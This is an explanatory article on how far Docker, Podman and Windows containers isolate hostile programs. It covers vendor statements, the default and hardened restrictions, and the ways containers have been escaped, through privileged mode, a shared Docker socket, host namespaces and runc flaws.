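# Are containers a security boundary? What Docker, Podman, gVisor and Kata Containers isolate

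## What the claim says and where it came from

A container is a way of running a program so that only part of the machine is visible to it. The program is packaged as an image with the libraries and files it needs. A tool such as Docker or Podman then starts it with its own file system, list of processes and network interfaces. NIST's *SP 800-190 (DRAFT)*, a guide from the US standards institute, defines containers as a form of operating system virtualization combined with software packaging.

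The dispute over containers is mostly about virtualization rather than packaging, and about what happens when the program inside is hostile or an attacker takes it over. Engineers often say that containers are not a security boundary. They can mean quite different things by this, and some of those claims are much easier to support than others.

### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and processes, and other programs reach all of these through it. A program that wants to open a file or a network connection makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor switches into a privileged mode, and the kernel checks that the request is allowed, carries it out and returns a result. Because the kernel does the checking and has full control of the machine, a bug in it can be very useful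 to an attacker. A program that can make the kernel write to the wrong memory may be able to give itself any permission.

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes running on the kernel of the host (the underlying machine and its operating system). The kernel restricts what these processes can see and do. Namespaces limit what they see. For example, processes in their own network namespace see only their own network interfaces. A container image contains no kernel. When a serious Linux kernel flaw became public in 2026, Broadcom told customers in *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* that the flaw did not directly affect its images, because images neither ship nor control the kernel they run on. This is correct, and it also means that no change to an image could have fixed the flaw.

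A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor, such as KVM, which is built into Linux, divides the real processor and memory among the virtual machines. A host program called the virtual machine monitor provides virtual disks and network cards. Programs inside a virtual machine make their system calls to the guest kernel rather than directly to the host's kernel.

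A program relies on libraries and system files, the kernel below them, and the hardware at the bottom. An ordinary process shares all of these layers with the other programs on the machine. A container has its own libraries and system files but shares the kernel and the hardware. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, and it interacts with the host through a small interface that the hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor provide. gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host, while Kata Containers puts the container inside a small virtual machine.

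### "Containers do not contain"

An early form of the slogan, "Containers do not contain", is a heading in Walsh (2014), *Are Docker containers really secure?* Daniel Walsh, a security engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, adapted the article from a talk at that year's DockerCon. The article does not use the phrase "security boundary".

Walsh was responding to people who told him that Docker containers were as secure as separate virtual machines. He had also seen people downloading random images and launching them on their hosts, and some hosting platforms letting users upload their own images to a machine they shared with other customers. A co-worker had summed up Docker as running random code from the Internet as root, the all-powerful administrator account on Linux.

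Walsh's advice was milder than his heading. He thought administrators who did not mix customers on one machine, and who followed good practice for the services inside the containers, could probably stop worrying. He advised treating a web server in a container like the same server outside one, which meant dropping privileges quickly, running as a non-root user where possible, getting the software from a trusted party, and regarding root inside the container as root outside it.

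The technical reason he gave was that Linux did not have a namespace for everything. Docker at the time used five, for processes, the network, mounts, the hostname and shared memory. His list of kernel subsystems without one had these entries:

- SELinux, an extra access-control layer in the kernel
- control groups (cgroups), which ration memory and processor time
- the file systems under /sys
- /proc/sys, /proc/sysrq-trigger, /proc/irq and /proc/bus, through which the kernel exposes settings and controls

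He also listed /dev/mem (the machine's raw memory), the disk devices, and kernel modules (code that loads into the kernel). He wrote that a privileged process that could reach any one of these could "own the system". He contrasted this with KVM, where an attacker has to subvert the guest kernel, find a flaw in the hypervisor, break through the SELinux rules around the virtual machine, and only then attack the host's kernel. A process in a container can make calls to the host's kernel from the start.

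The list names parts of the system that Linux did not divide between containers, but a process in a Docker container could not necessarily touch all of them. One reader pointed out under the article that Docker gave containers access to a very short list of approved devices, which did not include /dev/mem or the disks. Another reader asked why anyone should use a container rather than just a non-root user, if containers are safe only as long as the attacker cannot become root. Walsh doesn't really answer this in the article, because he mostly leaves aside what a container adds for a process that is *not* root.

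In *Docker security in the future*, a later article in the series that Red Hat reposted in March 2015, Walsh repeated that containers do not contain, but wrote that a main goal at both Red Hat and Docker was "to make this statement less true". He proposed two additions. User namespaces would translate user numbers, so that root inside the container would be an ordinary user outside. Seccomp filters would reduce the number of system calls a container could make. He put the total at over 600 and noted that a bug in any one of them could give an attacker higher privileges. He proposed blocking 17 by name, along with all calls for other processor architectures, and thought these two cuts could shrink the exposed part of the kernel by more than half. He also wanted to drop some old network protocols. Walsh acknowledged that all of these separations would still rely on the kernel, and that a kernel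 flaw within the container's reach might let an attacker switch them all off.

### What Microsoft and AWS undertake to defend

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in September 2018, defines a security boundary as "a logical separation between the code and data" of domains with different levels of trust. Its classic example is the separation between the kernel and ordinary programs. Taken alone, that definition would easily cover a container, but Microsoft narrows it by using the document to decide how to handle reported flaws. The company asks whether a flaw violates the goal or intent of a boundary or a security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise the flaw by default waits for a later version of Windows. An earlier draft was blunter. Threatpost reported that its test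 was whether a flaw broke "a promise" made by a boundary that Microsoft had "committed to defending".

A security boundary in this sense separates parties with different levels of trust, and its maker commits to treating any crossing as a flaw to fix. People who say containers are not a security boundary could be denying that containers provide this separation or that their makers have committed to defending it.

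Microsoft treats only one of the two kinds of Windows container as a security boundary. A Hyper-V isolated container runs inside a small virtual machine, so the virtual machine boundary covers it. A Windows Server container shares the host's kernel, and Microsoft added this kind to its list of "non-boundaries" in January 2019, explaining that it does not intend such containers for "hostile multitenancy", meaning tenants on one machine who cannot trust each other. Retellings usually omit Microsoft's qualification that if the program inside runs as an unprivileged user, the normal Windows boundaries still apply to it, and it should not be able to become administrator or reach other users' resources.

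Microsoft's separate documentation on container security has the same split. Microsoft commits to patching every escape from any type of Windows container, but it treats an escape by an administrator process as a non-security bug. Only an escape by a non-administrator process can go through its security procedure. Microsoft also writes that Linux containers provide similar isolation to Windows Server containers, and that it considers neither a "robust security boundary".

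Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, is more blunt. In November 2025, three flaws became public in runc, the program that sets up and starts containers for Docker and many other systems. AWS's bulletin about them is titled *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), after the flaws' numbers in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. It contains the words people now quote: "AWS does not consider containers a security boundary". It adds that AWS does not use containers to isolate customers from each other, and that the flaws therefore posed no cross-customer risk.

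This wording seems to be fairly new in AWS's runc bulletins. Two earlier ones, *runC Security Issue (CVE-2021-30465)* (2021) and *CVE-2024-21626* (2024), list repaired versions product by product and have no such sentence. In July and August 2025, AWS had also revised a blog post about ECS, its service for running containers, after research by Naor Haziz. Under the revised post, *Security considerations for running containers on Amazon ECS*, no container, ECS task or pod (a group of containers in the Kubernetes management system) counts as a boundary "unless explicitly stated". Tasks on AWS Fargate are the stated exception, because each runs in its own virtual machine. AWS calls the revisions clarifications, and they may be no more than that.

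The November bulletin also lists many fixes. AWS shipped fixed versions of runc across its products, even though it does not rely on containers to separate its customers from one another. It urged customers who do use containers to isolate workloads in their own environments to contact their operating system vendor.

### Three readings of the slogan

The claim that containers are not a security boundary can mean that no vendor promises to defend the isolation they provide, that this isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's, or that it stops nothing. Each meaning would need different evidence to support it.

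The Microsoft and AWS statements support the claim that nobody has promised that containers are a security boundary, at least when they share a kernel and hold mutually hostile tenants. The Linux kernel's developers have left the matter open. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds merged a document by Willy Tarreau on what counts as a security bug, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026). Its guarantees, set out in the Linux kernel documentation as *The Linux Kernel threat model*, concern users and capabilities (the separate privileges into which Linux divides root's power). One unprivileged user can keep data private from another, and a user without elevated capabilities cannot alter the kernel's memory or configuration. A bug that breaks these guarantees is a security breach.

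The document does not mention containers, and it refers readers elsewhere for user namespaces. It also does not count anything done by "the root user in the initial namespace" as a vulnerability. By default, root in a Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host, but fewer capabilities. The capability guarantee seems to cover such a process, but the exclusion for root seems to rule it out, and the document does not specify which takes precedence.

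However, SecurityWeek reported that Aleksa Sarai of SUSE, another Linux company, had disclosed the 2025 runc flaws as potential "full container breakouts", and that the flaws had CVE numbers, some vendors had received advance notice, and updates were out. Maintainers respond this way when they regard a crossing of the boundary as a flaw to fix, so "nobody defends it" is false as a general statement. The narrower claim that AWS and Microsoft will not stake their customers' separation on it still stands. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, as "purpose-built" for secure services with many tenants. The flaw was in the jailer, a companion program that puts common Linux barriers around each virtual machine as a second line of defence. AWS evidently thinks such barriers are worth a security bulletin when they back up a virtual machine.

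The claim that containers are weaker than virtual machines needs comparative evidence on how much privileged code the program inside can reach, how often escapes are found, and how quickly operators can close them. In *Exploring container security*, Google employees Allclair and Kaczorowski (2018) called a container a security boundary, "albeit not a very strong one", because its boundary is larger and more complex than a hypervisor's and has more room for vulnerabilities. Google's stated aim was to put at least two boundaries wherever the level of trust changes, so that a single failure would not let an attacker through.

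Four years earlier, the Linux developer Matthew Garrett had accepted in *Linux Container Security* (mjg59, 2014) that untrusted code can reach more privileged code from a container than from a virtual machine, even with seccomp, SELinux and fewer capabilities. He still called it "arguable" whether this makes containers less secure. After a kernel flaw, the operator of a container host patches one kernel and restarts the containers, which is faster than updating a separate kernel in every virtual machine. This argument has some force for flaws that already have a fix. It has less for escapes, because an attacker who breaks an unpatched guest kernel gains only that guest and would still have to get past the hypervisor.

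A company can promise to fix every flaw in a security boundary and still advise against relying on that boundary alone. Microsoft lists the separation between the kernel and non-administrative processes among the boundaries it will service, but writes in its container documentation that the kernel is not a sufficient boundary for hostile tenants.

People who repeat the claim tend to drop the word "strong". Aqua's *Container Isolation*, a blog post from a security vendor, quotes Google as writing that a container "isn't a strong security boundary" and presents this as meaning that a container is not a security boundary.

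The claim that containers *stop nothing* would be true only if a hostile program inside a container could do whatever it could do outside. Some official advice comes close to this claim. Walsh equated root inside a container with root outside. Microsoft tells developers to assume that any attack open to an elevated process on the host is also open to an elevated process in a container. AWS warns that containers can "potentially access any data on the instance", including credentials. But these are planning assumptions, not test results, and two of the three concern only privileged processes.

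The absolute version of the claim is false if a container's restrictions have prevented even one escape, and there are candidates. Netflix used user namespaces as part of its boundary and, in Aqua's second-hand account, avoided the effects of flaws that would otherwise have given containers unintended privileges. The case for layers comes from Jessie Frazelle, who added the default seccomp filter to Docker. In *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers*, she insists on more than one layer of security, so that an attacker who defeats one restriction still has to defeat another. Her argument is strongest where the layers overlap and fail independently. A flaw in the kernel, which enforces them all, is the obvious way for them to fail together.

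### Gravi's reply

In May 2026, the Debian developer Tianon Gravi responded to the slogan in *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)*, which calls the slogan "technically defensible but practically sloppy" (Gravi, 2026). He concedes that containers share a kernel and that a kernel exploit crosses a container's boundary where it would not cross a virtual machine's. He says past escapes confirm this and names three flaws. The concession is a little muddled, since only one of them, CVE-2022-0492, was in the kernel. CVE-2019-5736 was in runc, the program that sets up the container, and so was CVE-2024-21626, as AWS's bulletin on it shows. The boundary therefore depends on the setup program as well as the kernel.

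Gravi objects that people who say containers are not a security boundary almost never state what they are comparing containers with. They mean that containers are not as strong a boundary as virtual machines, but their listeners wrongly conclude that there is no point in using containers for isolation. A team choosing between a container and a virtual machine does have a reason to prefer the virtual machine, but the slogan is unhelpful or misleading for a team choosing between a container and running the program directly on the host.

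The slogan also usually leaves out the attacker, although the same container may be adequate against one threat and not another. Docker now sells a separate sandbox for coding agents, and a contributor to its blog argued that a shared kernel was fine when the threat was bugs in software you had written and reviewed yourself, but is not fine for an agent.

Instead of the slogan, Gravi proposes that a container's security boundary is only partly in place by default. A virtual machine always comes with a hypervisor, while Docker comes with what he considers a reasonable foundation of default restrictions and leaves the rest to whoever runs the container. He adds a few options at start-up that run the container as a non-root user, prevent programs inside from gaining privileges, make the container's root file system read-only, and drop every capability the program does not need. He also rules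 out the "privileged" mode. None of this requires new infrastructure, but the operator has to do it and may not know it is needed.

Gravi goes further, writing that default Docker does not strongly isolate parties who distrust each other, "but a hardened configuration does". The cloud providers disagree with him on this. Hardening reduces what a hostile program can reach in the kernel, but the kernel is still shared, and Gravi has already granted that a kernel exploit can cross the boundary. Microsoft says that measures such as AppArmor (an access-control layer like SELinux) make an exploit less likely but do not guarantee protection. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often people find usable flaws in the part of the kernel that remains reachable. Gravi's main evidence on that is contained.af, a public contest in which Frazelle for years dared people to escape from a container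 under her seccomp filter. To his knowledge, nobody ever did. This counts in the filter's favour, though someone with a working kernel exploit might have kept it for a more valuable target.

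## What a default Docker or Podman container prevents

Gravi's argument depends on how much Docker sets up by default. When someone types `docker run` with an image name, the command-line tool sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service that runs as root on the host unless the user has opted for rootless mode. The daemon puts a writable layer over the image, as Docker describes it, and then calls runc to start the container. runc creates namespaces and a control group, switches to the new root file system, covers some sensitive paths, loads a seccomp filter and an AppArmor profile, and drops most of root's capabilities. After this setup, it replaces itself with the program from the image. Podman goes through much the same steps without a daemon.

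The program therefore starts with every restriction in place and can't simply remove them. But the restrictions overlap a lot, and some do less than their names suggest.

### What the program can see

Walsh counted five namespaces in Docker in 2014. Docker has since added one that hides the host's control groups. Its release notes (Docker, 2026) also list a private time namespace as a default from version 29.5.0, released in May 2026.

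The process namespace keeps a program in the container from stopping processes outside it. To stop a process, a program has to give the kernel that process's number, and the host's processes have no numbers inside the container. Processes can still affect each other in other ways, such as by using up the same memory or communicating over the network. Docker's statement that processes in a container "cannot see, and even less affect" those in another container or on the host is therefore right about process numbers but too strong in general.

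A network namespace gives each container its own network interfaces, but it does not act as a firewall. Docker compares the containers on one host to physical machines on a common Ethernet switch. Like those machines, containers can normally reach each other and the outside world unless the operator restricts them. Docker also warns that if its daemon accepts commands over the network, containers may still be able to reach it when a firewall keeps other hosts out.

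The time namespace gives a container its own count of the time since the machine started, but the whole machine shares one date and time of day. Docker therefore stops containers from setting the clock by withholding the required capability and using a seccomp filter. The kernel's keyring, which holds keys and passwords for programs, has no namespace, so Docker blocks the three system calls that use it.

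The new root file system keeps the program away from the user's files. The program can't read the host's SSH keys because no path inside the container leads to them, although nothing there forbids reading them. Sharing a host directory with the container removes this protection for the files in that directory. Docker can share any directory on the host, including the root directory, and according to Docker, it does so without limiting the container's access rights. A developer who shares a whole home directory so that a build can find its source code also shares the SSH keys stored there.

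The program also gets /proc and /sys, and most of what they contain still has no namespace, which Walsh complained about in 2014. The runtime therefore covers some files, such as /proc/kcore (a view of the kernel's memory), and makes others read-only, including all four /proc paths on Walsh's list. A program can still learn a lot about the host from the rest. For instance, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*, the `free` tool shows the host's available swap space, regardless of the container's own limit.

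### What remains of root

A program in a Docker container runs as root unless the image or the operator names another user. As root, it has only 14 of Linux's roughly 40 capabilities by default, according to a Datadog security checklist rule, *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary*. Podman keeps 11, according to *containers.conf(5)*, Arch Linux's manual page for Podman's configuration file. An earlier Podman blog post listed 10, and the current list adds SYS_CHROOT.

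- CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, FSETID and SETFCAP let the program change who owns a file, ignore file permissions and attach capabilities to files.
- SETUID, SETGID and SETPCAP let it switch to another user or group and adjust its own capabilities.
- KILL, NET_BIND_SERVICE and SYS_CHROOT let it signal any process it can see, listen on low-numbered network ports and change a process's root directory.
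- AUDIT_WRITE, MKNOD and NET_RAW let it write to the kernel's audit log, create device files and build network packets by hand. Ubuntu's *containers.conf.5.gz* names these as the three that Docker keeps and Podman does not.

DAC_OVERRIDE matters most when the operator shares a host directory. Root in the container can then read and change every file there, including files restricted to other host users, unless a user namespace maps root's user ID to a different one on the host.

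MKNOD lets a program create a device file for the host's disk. Opening that file would let the program read everything on the disk, but the container's control group blocks this because its list of permitted devices excludes the host's disks. NET_RAW has no similar safeguard. A program with this capability can send forged packets to other containers on the same network, which is a good reason for Podman to leave it out.

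A default Docker container can't mount anything or load kernel modules. It can use raw networking, create device files and change a file's owner, because Docker keeps the capabilities for these. Docker's own explanation is easy to misread because it gives all five as examples of what a reduced set of capabilities can block, not what the default set does block.

The most important capabilities that Docker and Podman remove are SYS_ADMIN, which allows mounting filesystems and many other administrative tasks, and SYS_MODULE, which allows loading code into the kernel. The container software drops these capabilities at the start, and Red Hat notes that a program can't regain them later, even by running a setuid program (a file that runs with its owner's privileges instead of the caller's).

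### Which system calls the filter blocks

The seccomp filter applies to every process in the container, including root processes. Docker uses an allowlist. A system call that is not on the list fails with a "permission denied" error, and a few calls on the list are allowed only with certain arguments.

Docker (2015) gives the usual figure, that the filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, and Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* repeats it. But Docker added that figure in February 2016 to a page it had started in November 2015, and the page's table of blocked calls now has 55 entries. That isn't an exact count either. Docker says the table is incomplete, and the filter blocks some of the listed calls only in certain cases. It blocks `ptrace`, which debuggers use, only on kernels older than version 4.8, and `socket` only for two kinds of socket. At least one entry has been out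 of date since a release in May 2026.

Neither number is a good measure of protection. Docker marks seven of the 55 calls as obsolete, so blocking them has no downside but probably adds little protection. It notes that a missing capability already blocks 35 of the 55, at least in part. For example, a program that tries to load a kernel module would fail even without the filter, because it doesn't have the SYS_MODULE capability.

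The filter adds the most protection where capabilities don't apply. On many Linux systems, for example, an unprivileged process can create a user namespace and, inside it, reach kernel code that normally only root can reach. Docker's filter blocks this, along with the keyring calls, a performance-measurement call that could leak information about the host, and, since fairly recently, io_uring.

io_uring is a fast way for a program to hand the kernel batches of requests, such as reads and writes, through queues in shared memory. Docker originally allowed it. In a comment under LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020), a reader reported that the default profile had included io_uring since the year before. By March 2024 it was gone. The bug report in GitHub's *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile* concerns Docker 25.0.4, where a program that tried to use io_uring got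 "operation not permitted", although the older interface for the same purpose still worked. The reason that Docker gives is that io_uring had vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit to break out of containers.

Podman's default seccomp profile has also blocked io_uring. In *testenv*, osmith imported a copy of the profile for a telecoms project and planned a second change to turn io_uring back on, so the block was in place by then. Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, added its own io_uring block in release 4.42.0. Krasikov reported on Docker's forum that turning off the seccomp profile did not remove that block.

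Because the default filter has changed over time, a container run with Docker's defaults in 2021 could have exposed quite different parts of the kernel from one run in 2025.

An allowlist has the advantage of blocking new system calls until somebody approves them, but this can also break programs. Linux 6.11 introduced a call named `uretprobe`, which speeds up a kind of tracing. Ordinary programs never choose to make this call, but the kernel causes a program to make it when someone is tracing that program. LWN reported that Docker's filter didn't recognise the call and blocked it, causing containers to crash.

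Docker's filter profile also allows some extra calls when the operator adds the matching capability. Adding SYS_ADMIN, for example, may therefore get a container's `mount` call past both the capability check and the filter.

### AppArmor and SELinux

On hosts that use AppArmor, such as Ubuntu, Docker generates a profile named docker-default and applies it to every container unless the operator overrides it or uses privileged mode. An older copy of the template, in the source code of Google's Fuchsia operating system, forbids mounting, all access to /proc/kcore, and writing to most of /proc and /sys. Most of these rules repeat restrictions that the capabilities and the covered paths already impose. Docker describes these templates as an extra safety net that "overlaps greatly with capabilities".

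The overlap between layers that Frazelle insisted on has been useful at least once. In June 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in its image-building software. A crafted request could switch off both seccomp and AppArmor for a build step's container without the user's permission. The limits on capabilities still applied, so an attacker would have had many more system calls available but not the SYS_ADMIN or SYS_MODULE capabilities.

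SELinux, which Red Hat's systems use, controls access by labels on processes and files instead of by file paths. A process with a container label can use files with a matching label, so SELinux can refuse access to a host file even after the program has found a path to it. On a host with SELinux, Podman applies these labels by default, but Docker applies them only if the administrator turns on a daemon option, according to Docker's release notes. A Docker container on such a host may therefore have neither an AppArmor profile nor an SELinux label to restrict it. This default is worth checking because Docker relied on both systems in 2026 to close a gap that its seccomp filter couldn't close without breaking 32-bit programs.

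### Memory and processor time

Control groups are meant to stop a single container from bringing down the machine by using up its resources. According to Docker, they play no part in protecting one container's data from other containers.

By default, Docker sets no limit on memory or processor time, so a container can use as much as the kernel allows. When the host runs out of memory, the kernel kills processes to free some, and it can kill any process on the machine. Docker adjusts its own daemon's priority to make it less likely to be killed but leaves the container's priority alone, so the kernel will probably kill something in the container first. Even so, Docker warns that killing the wrong process can effectively take down the whole system.

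### Six things a hostile program might try

Suppose a program runs as root in a default Docker container on an Ubuntu host. The operator has shared no directories and added no options. The program tries six harmful actions.

| Attempt | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's SSH keys | Fails | The container has its own root file system, and no path in it leads to the keys. |
| Kill a process on the host | Fails | The process has no number in the container's process namespace. The KILL capability doesn't help. |
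| Load a kernel module | Fails | The seccomp filter refuses the call. Without the filter, the lack of SYS_MODULE would stop it. |
| Mount one of the host's disks | Fails | The seccomp filter refuses the call. The lack of SYS_ADMIN, the AppArmor profile and the list of permitted devices also stand in the way. |
| Fill the memory | Succeeds | Docker sets no limit, and the kernel may start killing processes on the host. |
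| Send data to the internet | Succeeds | The container has a working network connection, and no default layer filters what goes out. |

The results are the same under Podman, although the details differ.

A reader asked Walsh what a container adds for a non-root user, and the table shows part of the answer. A program that an ordinary user runs directly on the host can't load a kernel module or mount a disk either, but it can read that user's SSH keys and kill the user's other processes. The container's clearest advantage over an ordinary process is therefore in the first two rows, which depend on namespaces and the root file system. The four obstacles to mounting a disk are there mostly because Docker starts the program as root.

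The last row limits the protection in the first. A program that can reach the internet can send out anything it can read, which may include source code in a shared folder or a password that the operator passed to the container in an environment variable. The default container protects secrets by hiding them from the program, so it does not stop the program from sending out secrets that the operator has put inside.

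"Fails" in the table means that the kernel refuses the request, so the table leaves out attacks on the kernel itself.

### What a hardened command adds

Gravi's "assembly" consists mainly of options on the same command. A typical version looks like this:

```
docker run --user 1000:1000 --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --cap-drop ALL \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --pids-limit 256 IMAGE
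```

**`--user`** runs the program as an ordinary user. This is probably the most useful option, because the program starts with none of Docker's 14 capabilities active, and file permissions restrict it in any directory the operator shares. Docker describes containers as quite secure by default, "especially if you run your processes as non-privileged users". The option breaks images that install packages when they start or write to directories that root owns. It can also stop the program from writing to a shared folder that belongs to a different user number.

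**`no-new-privileges`** prevents one way around the first option. Many images contain setuid programs such as `su`, which could let the ordinary user become root again, with Docker's default capabilities. This option makes the kernel ignore the setuid bit. `su` and `sudo` stop working, as intended, but this can break start-up scripts that use them.

**`--cap-drop ALL`** permanently removes the 14 capabilities. If the program already runs as an ordinary user and can't gain privileges, this changes very little in normal operation, but it is a safeguard if one of the other options is missing or fails. It matters much more for a program that has to run as root. A web server that starts as root and then switches to another user will fail without SETUID and SETGID, and a start-up script that corrects file ownership will fail without CHOWN. Docker and Datadog both recommend dropping all capabilities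 and adding back the ones the program needs, which somebody has to identify.

**`--read-only`** stops the program from changing its own root file system. By default, it can write to a layer over the image, and those changes persist when the container restarts, so an intruder could leave a modified program behind. The option breaks programs that write logs, caches or temporary files to unexpected places. Adding `--tmpfs /tmp` fixes the most common case by giving the program a writable directory in memory. An intruder can still write there and in any shared directory that isn't read-only.

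**`--memory`** sets a hard memory limit, and by default the kernel kills processes in the container when they exceed it, so a large build may fail partway through. If the operator sets only `--memory`, the container can also use an equal amount of swap on a host that has it, so Docker's example of a 300 MB limit allows 600 MB in total. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value as `--memory` prevents this. **`--pids-limit`** caps the number of processes, which stops a program from overwhelming the host by starting endless copies of itself. A legitimate build that runs many processes in parallel can also reach this limit.

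This long command changes only one of the six results in the table: the program can no longer fill the host's memory. The program can still send data to the internet, because none of these options affects the network. `--network none` would stop this, but it would also block package downloads and every other legitimate connection. The options also don't protect SSH keys in a shared home directory if the program runs under the same user ID as their owner.

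The hardening measures are still worth using. Several block actions the table doesn't test, such as forging packets with NET_RAW or ignoring permissions in a shared folder, and a program without capabilities can reach less of the kernel. But hardening mostly makes it harder for an attacker who already has a foothold in the container to do something worse. If the main worry is stolen data, it's better to look first at what the container can read and where it can connect.

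Few operators seem to use even the simple options. According to Red Hat's *secure your containers one weird trick*, "almost no one ever tightens the security on a container". This is an impression rather than a survey finding, but it is plausible because Docker chose its defaults so that most programs would run without changes, and every option above can stop some program from running.

### The contained.af challenge

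Gravi's evidence that the restrictions hold was contained.af, Frazelle's public invitation to escape from a container. The project was more modest than its reputation, and its own description, included in Ecosyste.ms' *contained.af*, a catalogue entry for the source code, is "A stupid game for learning about containers, capabilities, and syscalls." A list of security exercises includes an instruction to email the author after breaking out. The entry mentions no prize. The code dates from May 2016 and was last changed in May 2023.

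If nobody escaped in that time, curious and fairly skilled people at least couldn't easily get around the restrictions. That is useful to know because people often escape a badly designed sandbox within days. But it is very weak evidence that the restrictions would stop a criminal group or an intelligence agency, which would hardly use a kernel exploit for the chance to send an email.

Docker's handling of io_uring is a more specific reason for doubt. Its default filter allowed io_uring from about 2019, roughly the second half of the game's active life, and Docker later blocked it because attackers could use its flaws to break out. If the game's containers ran under that filter on a kernel with io_uring, there was probably a way out for years that nobody reported.

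## How a process gets out of a container

None of the six attempts in the table attacked the software that builds and enforces the container. A container escape gives a program access to the host, or to another container, that the container should have denied it. This can happen because the operator starts the container with an option that opens the host to it, because the container runtime sets up or enters the container incorrectly, or because a kernel bug makes the kernel's own restrictions ineffective. People tend to call all three "container escapes", but different people have to fix them, and bad options are much weaker evidence about containers as a design than the other two are.

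### Options that open the host

Docker provides the `--privileged` option for containers that have to administer the machine they run on, for instance to manage its devices or to run Docker inside Docker. The option gives the program all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, and it turns off the seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile. This removes all four restrictions that keep a default container from the host's disk, so root in a privileged container can mount the disk and then read or change any file on the machine. The container still has its own process list and root file system, but these now provide little protection.

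The kernel permits the mount because the operator gave the program the capability for it, so no software has failed. Docker warns in its docs that such a container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can get a root shell on the host. It advises operators to grant individual capabilities instead. That works well for narrow capabilities but less well for SYS_ADMIN, which covers so many administrative tasks that a container with it already has much of the access that privileged mode gives.

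A program can also reach the host through the Docker daemon. The daemon receives commands through a socket, a special file that programs on the same machine can connect to. Build servers and monitoring tools often run in containers and need to start or inspect other containers, so operators share the socket with them. A program inside such a container can then tell the daemon to start a new container with any options. The new container could share the host's root directory and, as Docker warns, alter the files there "without any restriction".

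The original container keeps all its restrictions while this happens, including the seccomp filter, and its program gains no capabilities. But the daemon carries out the program's commands, and the daemon runs as root outside the container. Sharing the socket read-only stops the program from deleting or replacing the socket file, but the program can still send commands through it.

For the same reason, anyone with access to a root Docker daemon effectively has root on the host, even from outside a container. By default only root can use the socket, so an ordinary user has to type `sudo` before each Docker command. Many developers avoid this by adding themselves to the `docker` group. Docker warns that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user", and that permanent membership gives every process in the user's login session access to the socket. A malicious package that a developer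 installs outside any container could therefore become root without a password.

Docker's documentation describes how to require a password for the group, but warns that this "isn't a security boundary against malicious code running as your user". Such code can alter the user's shell settings or scripts and then wait for the user to type the password. For stronger isolation, Docker recommends rootless mode or a virtual machine.

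Early versions of the Docker daemon listened on a local network port. Docker moved to the socket file in version 0.5.2, partly because a web page in the user's browser could have sent commands to that port. An operator can still open the daemon to the network, but the daemon now refuses to start if the connection is unencrypted. If a website creates containers for its visitors and passes their input to the daemon without careful checks, a visitor may be able to create a container with whatever access they want.

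According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, containers can write to folders shared from the host by default, so a process in a container can change or delete important system files on the host. Even a folder without system files can let a process escape if something on the host later runs what the container wrote there. For example, a developer might share only a project folder and then run its build script outside the container. If a program in the container has changed the script, the changed script runs with all of the developer's rights. The `readonly` option prevents this, but a build usually has to write its results somewhere.

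Operators can also let a container share one of the host's namespaces. With `--pid=host`, the container sees the host's processes and their process IDs, so the second row of the table no longer holds. The KILL capability lets root in the container stop those processes, unless AppArmor or SELinux blocks this. If the operator also adds the capability that debuggers need, a program in the container can take control of a host process and act with that process's rights. With `--network=host`, the container can connect to services that accept connections only from the machine itself. Developers often leave such services without a password because nothing outside the machine can reach them. How much a shared namespace exposes therefore depends on what else runs on the host. For example, the container could read a database that has no password, or take over the whole machine through a service that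 runs commands as root.

Running a container as privileged or with `--pid=host` does less damage on a laptop with Docker Desktop than on a Linux server, because Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, and that machine is their "host". According to Docker, these containers can access the inside of the virtual machine and its Docker daemon, but on the user's computer they can reach only the files the user has shared. The file server that passes on these files runs as the user, so root in a container can't use it to open files that belong to the administrator.

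Only the operator can fix an escape of this kind, because each option works as documented and Docker has nothing to patch. Software makers can choose safer defaults, and two industry bodies, the OpenSSF and the Open Container Initiative, are working on standard ones, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), a summary from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes.

Docker points out that an operator can also share the host's root file system, or even its disk, with a virtual machine, so these escapes don't show that containers are weaker than virtual machines. Containers probably make the mistake easier, since it takes one short option that people can copy from installation instructions.

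### Flaws in the container runtime

runc starts on the host as root, at least when an ordinary Docker daemon launches it. It then has to build a container out of files from an image that a stranger may have written. It runs again whenever someone uses `docker exec` to start another command in an existing container, and by then an intruder may have changed the files inside. So there is always a short period when runc still has access to the host and is already handling files that the container controls. If the container can influence which file runc opens, mounts or writes to, it can turn runc's access to its own ends. Five serious flaws published between 2019 and 2025 follow this pattern.

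CVE-2019-5736 allowed a malicious container to overwrite the host's copy of runc and so run code as root on the host. This was possible because a runc process inside the container could still reach its own program file on the host through the kernel's /proc files. In the announcement, *CVE-2019-5736*, runc maintainer Sarai (2019) described two situations in which this could happen. Someone could create a container from the attacker's image, or use `docker exec` on a container that the attacker had previously been able to write to. Both required a command to run as root in the container, but any command would do, so an administrator investigating a suspicious container could trigger the attack.

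The fixed runc runs from a sealed copy of itself in memory, so the container can't reach the original file. One developer objected that this was more of a workaround than a fix for the root cause. Sarai disagreed because the copy also protects against other attacks. He added that the flaw would not have been a problem if everyone had used correctly configured user namespaces (Edge, 2019, *A container-confinement breakout*, on the Linux news site LWN).

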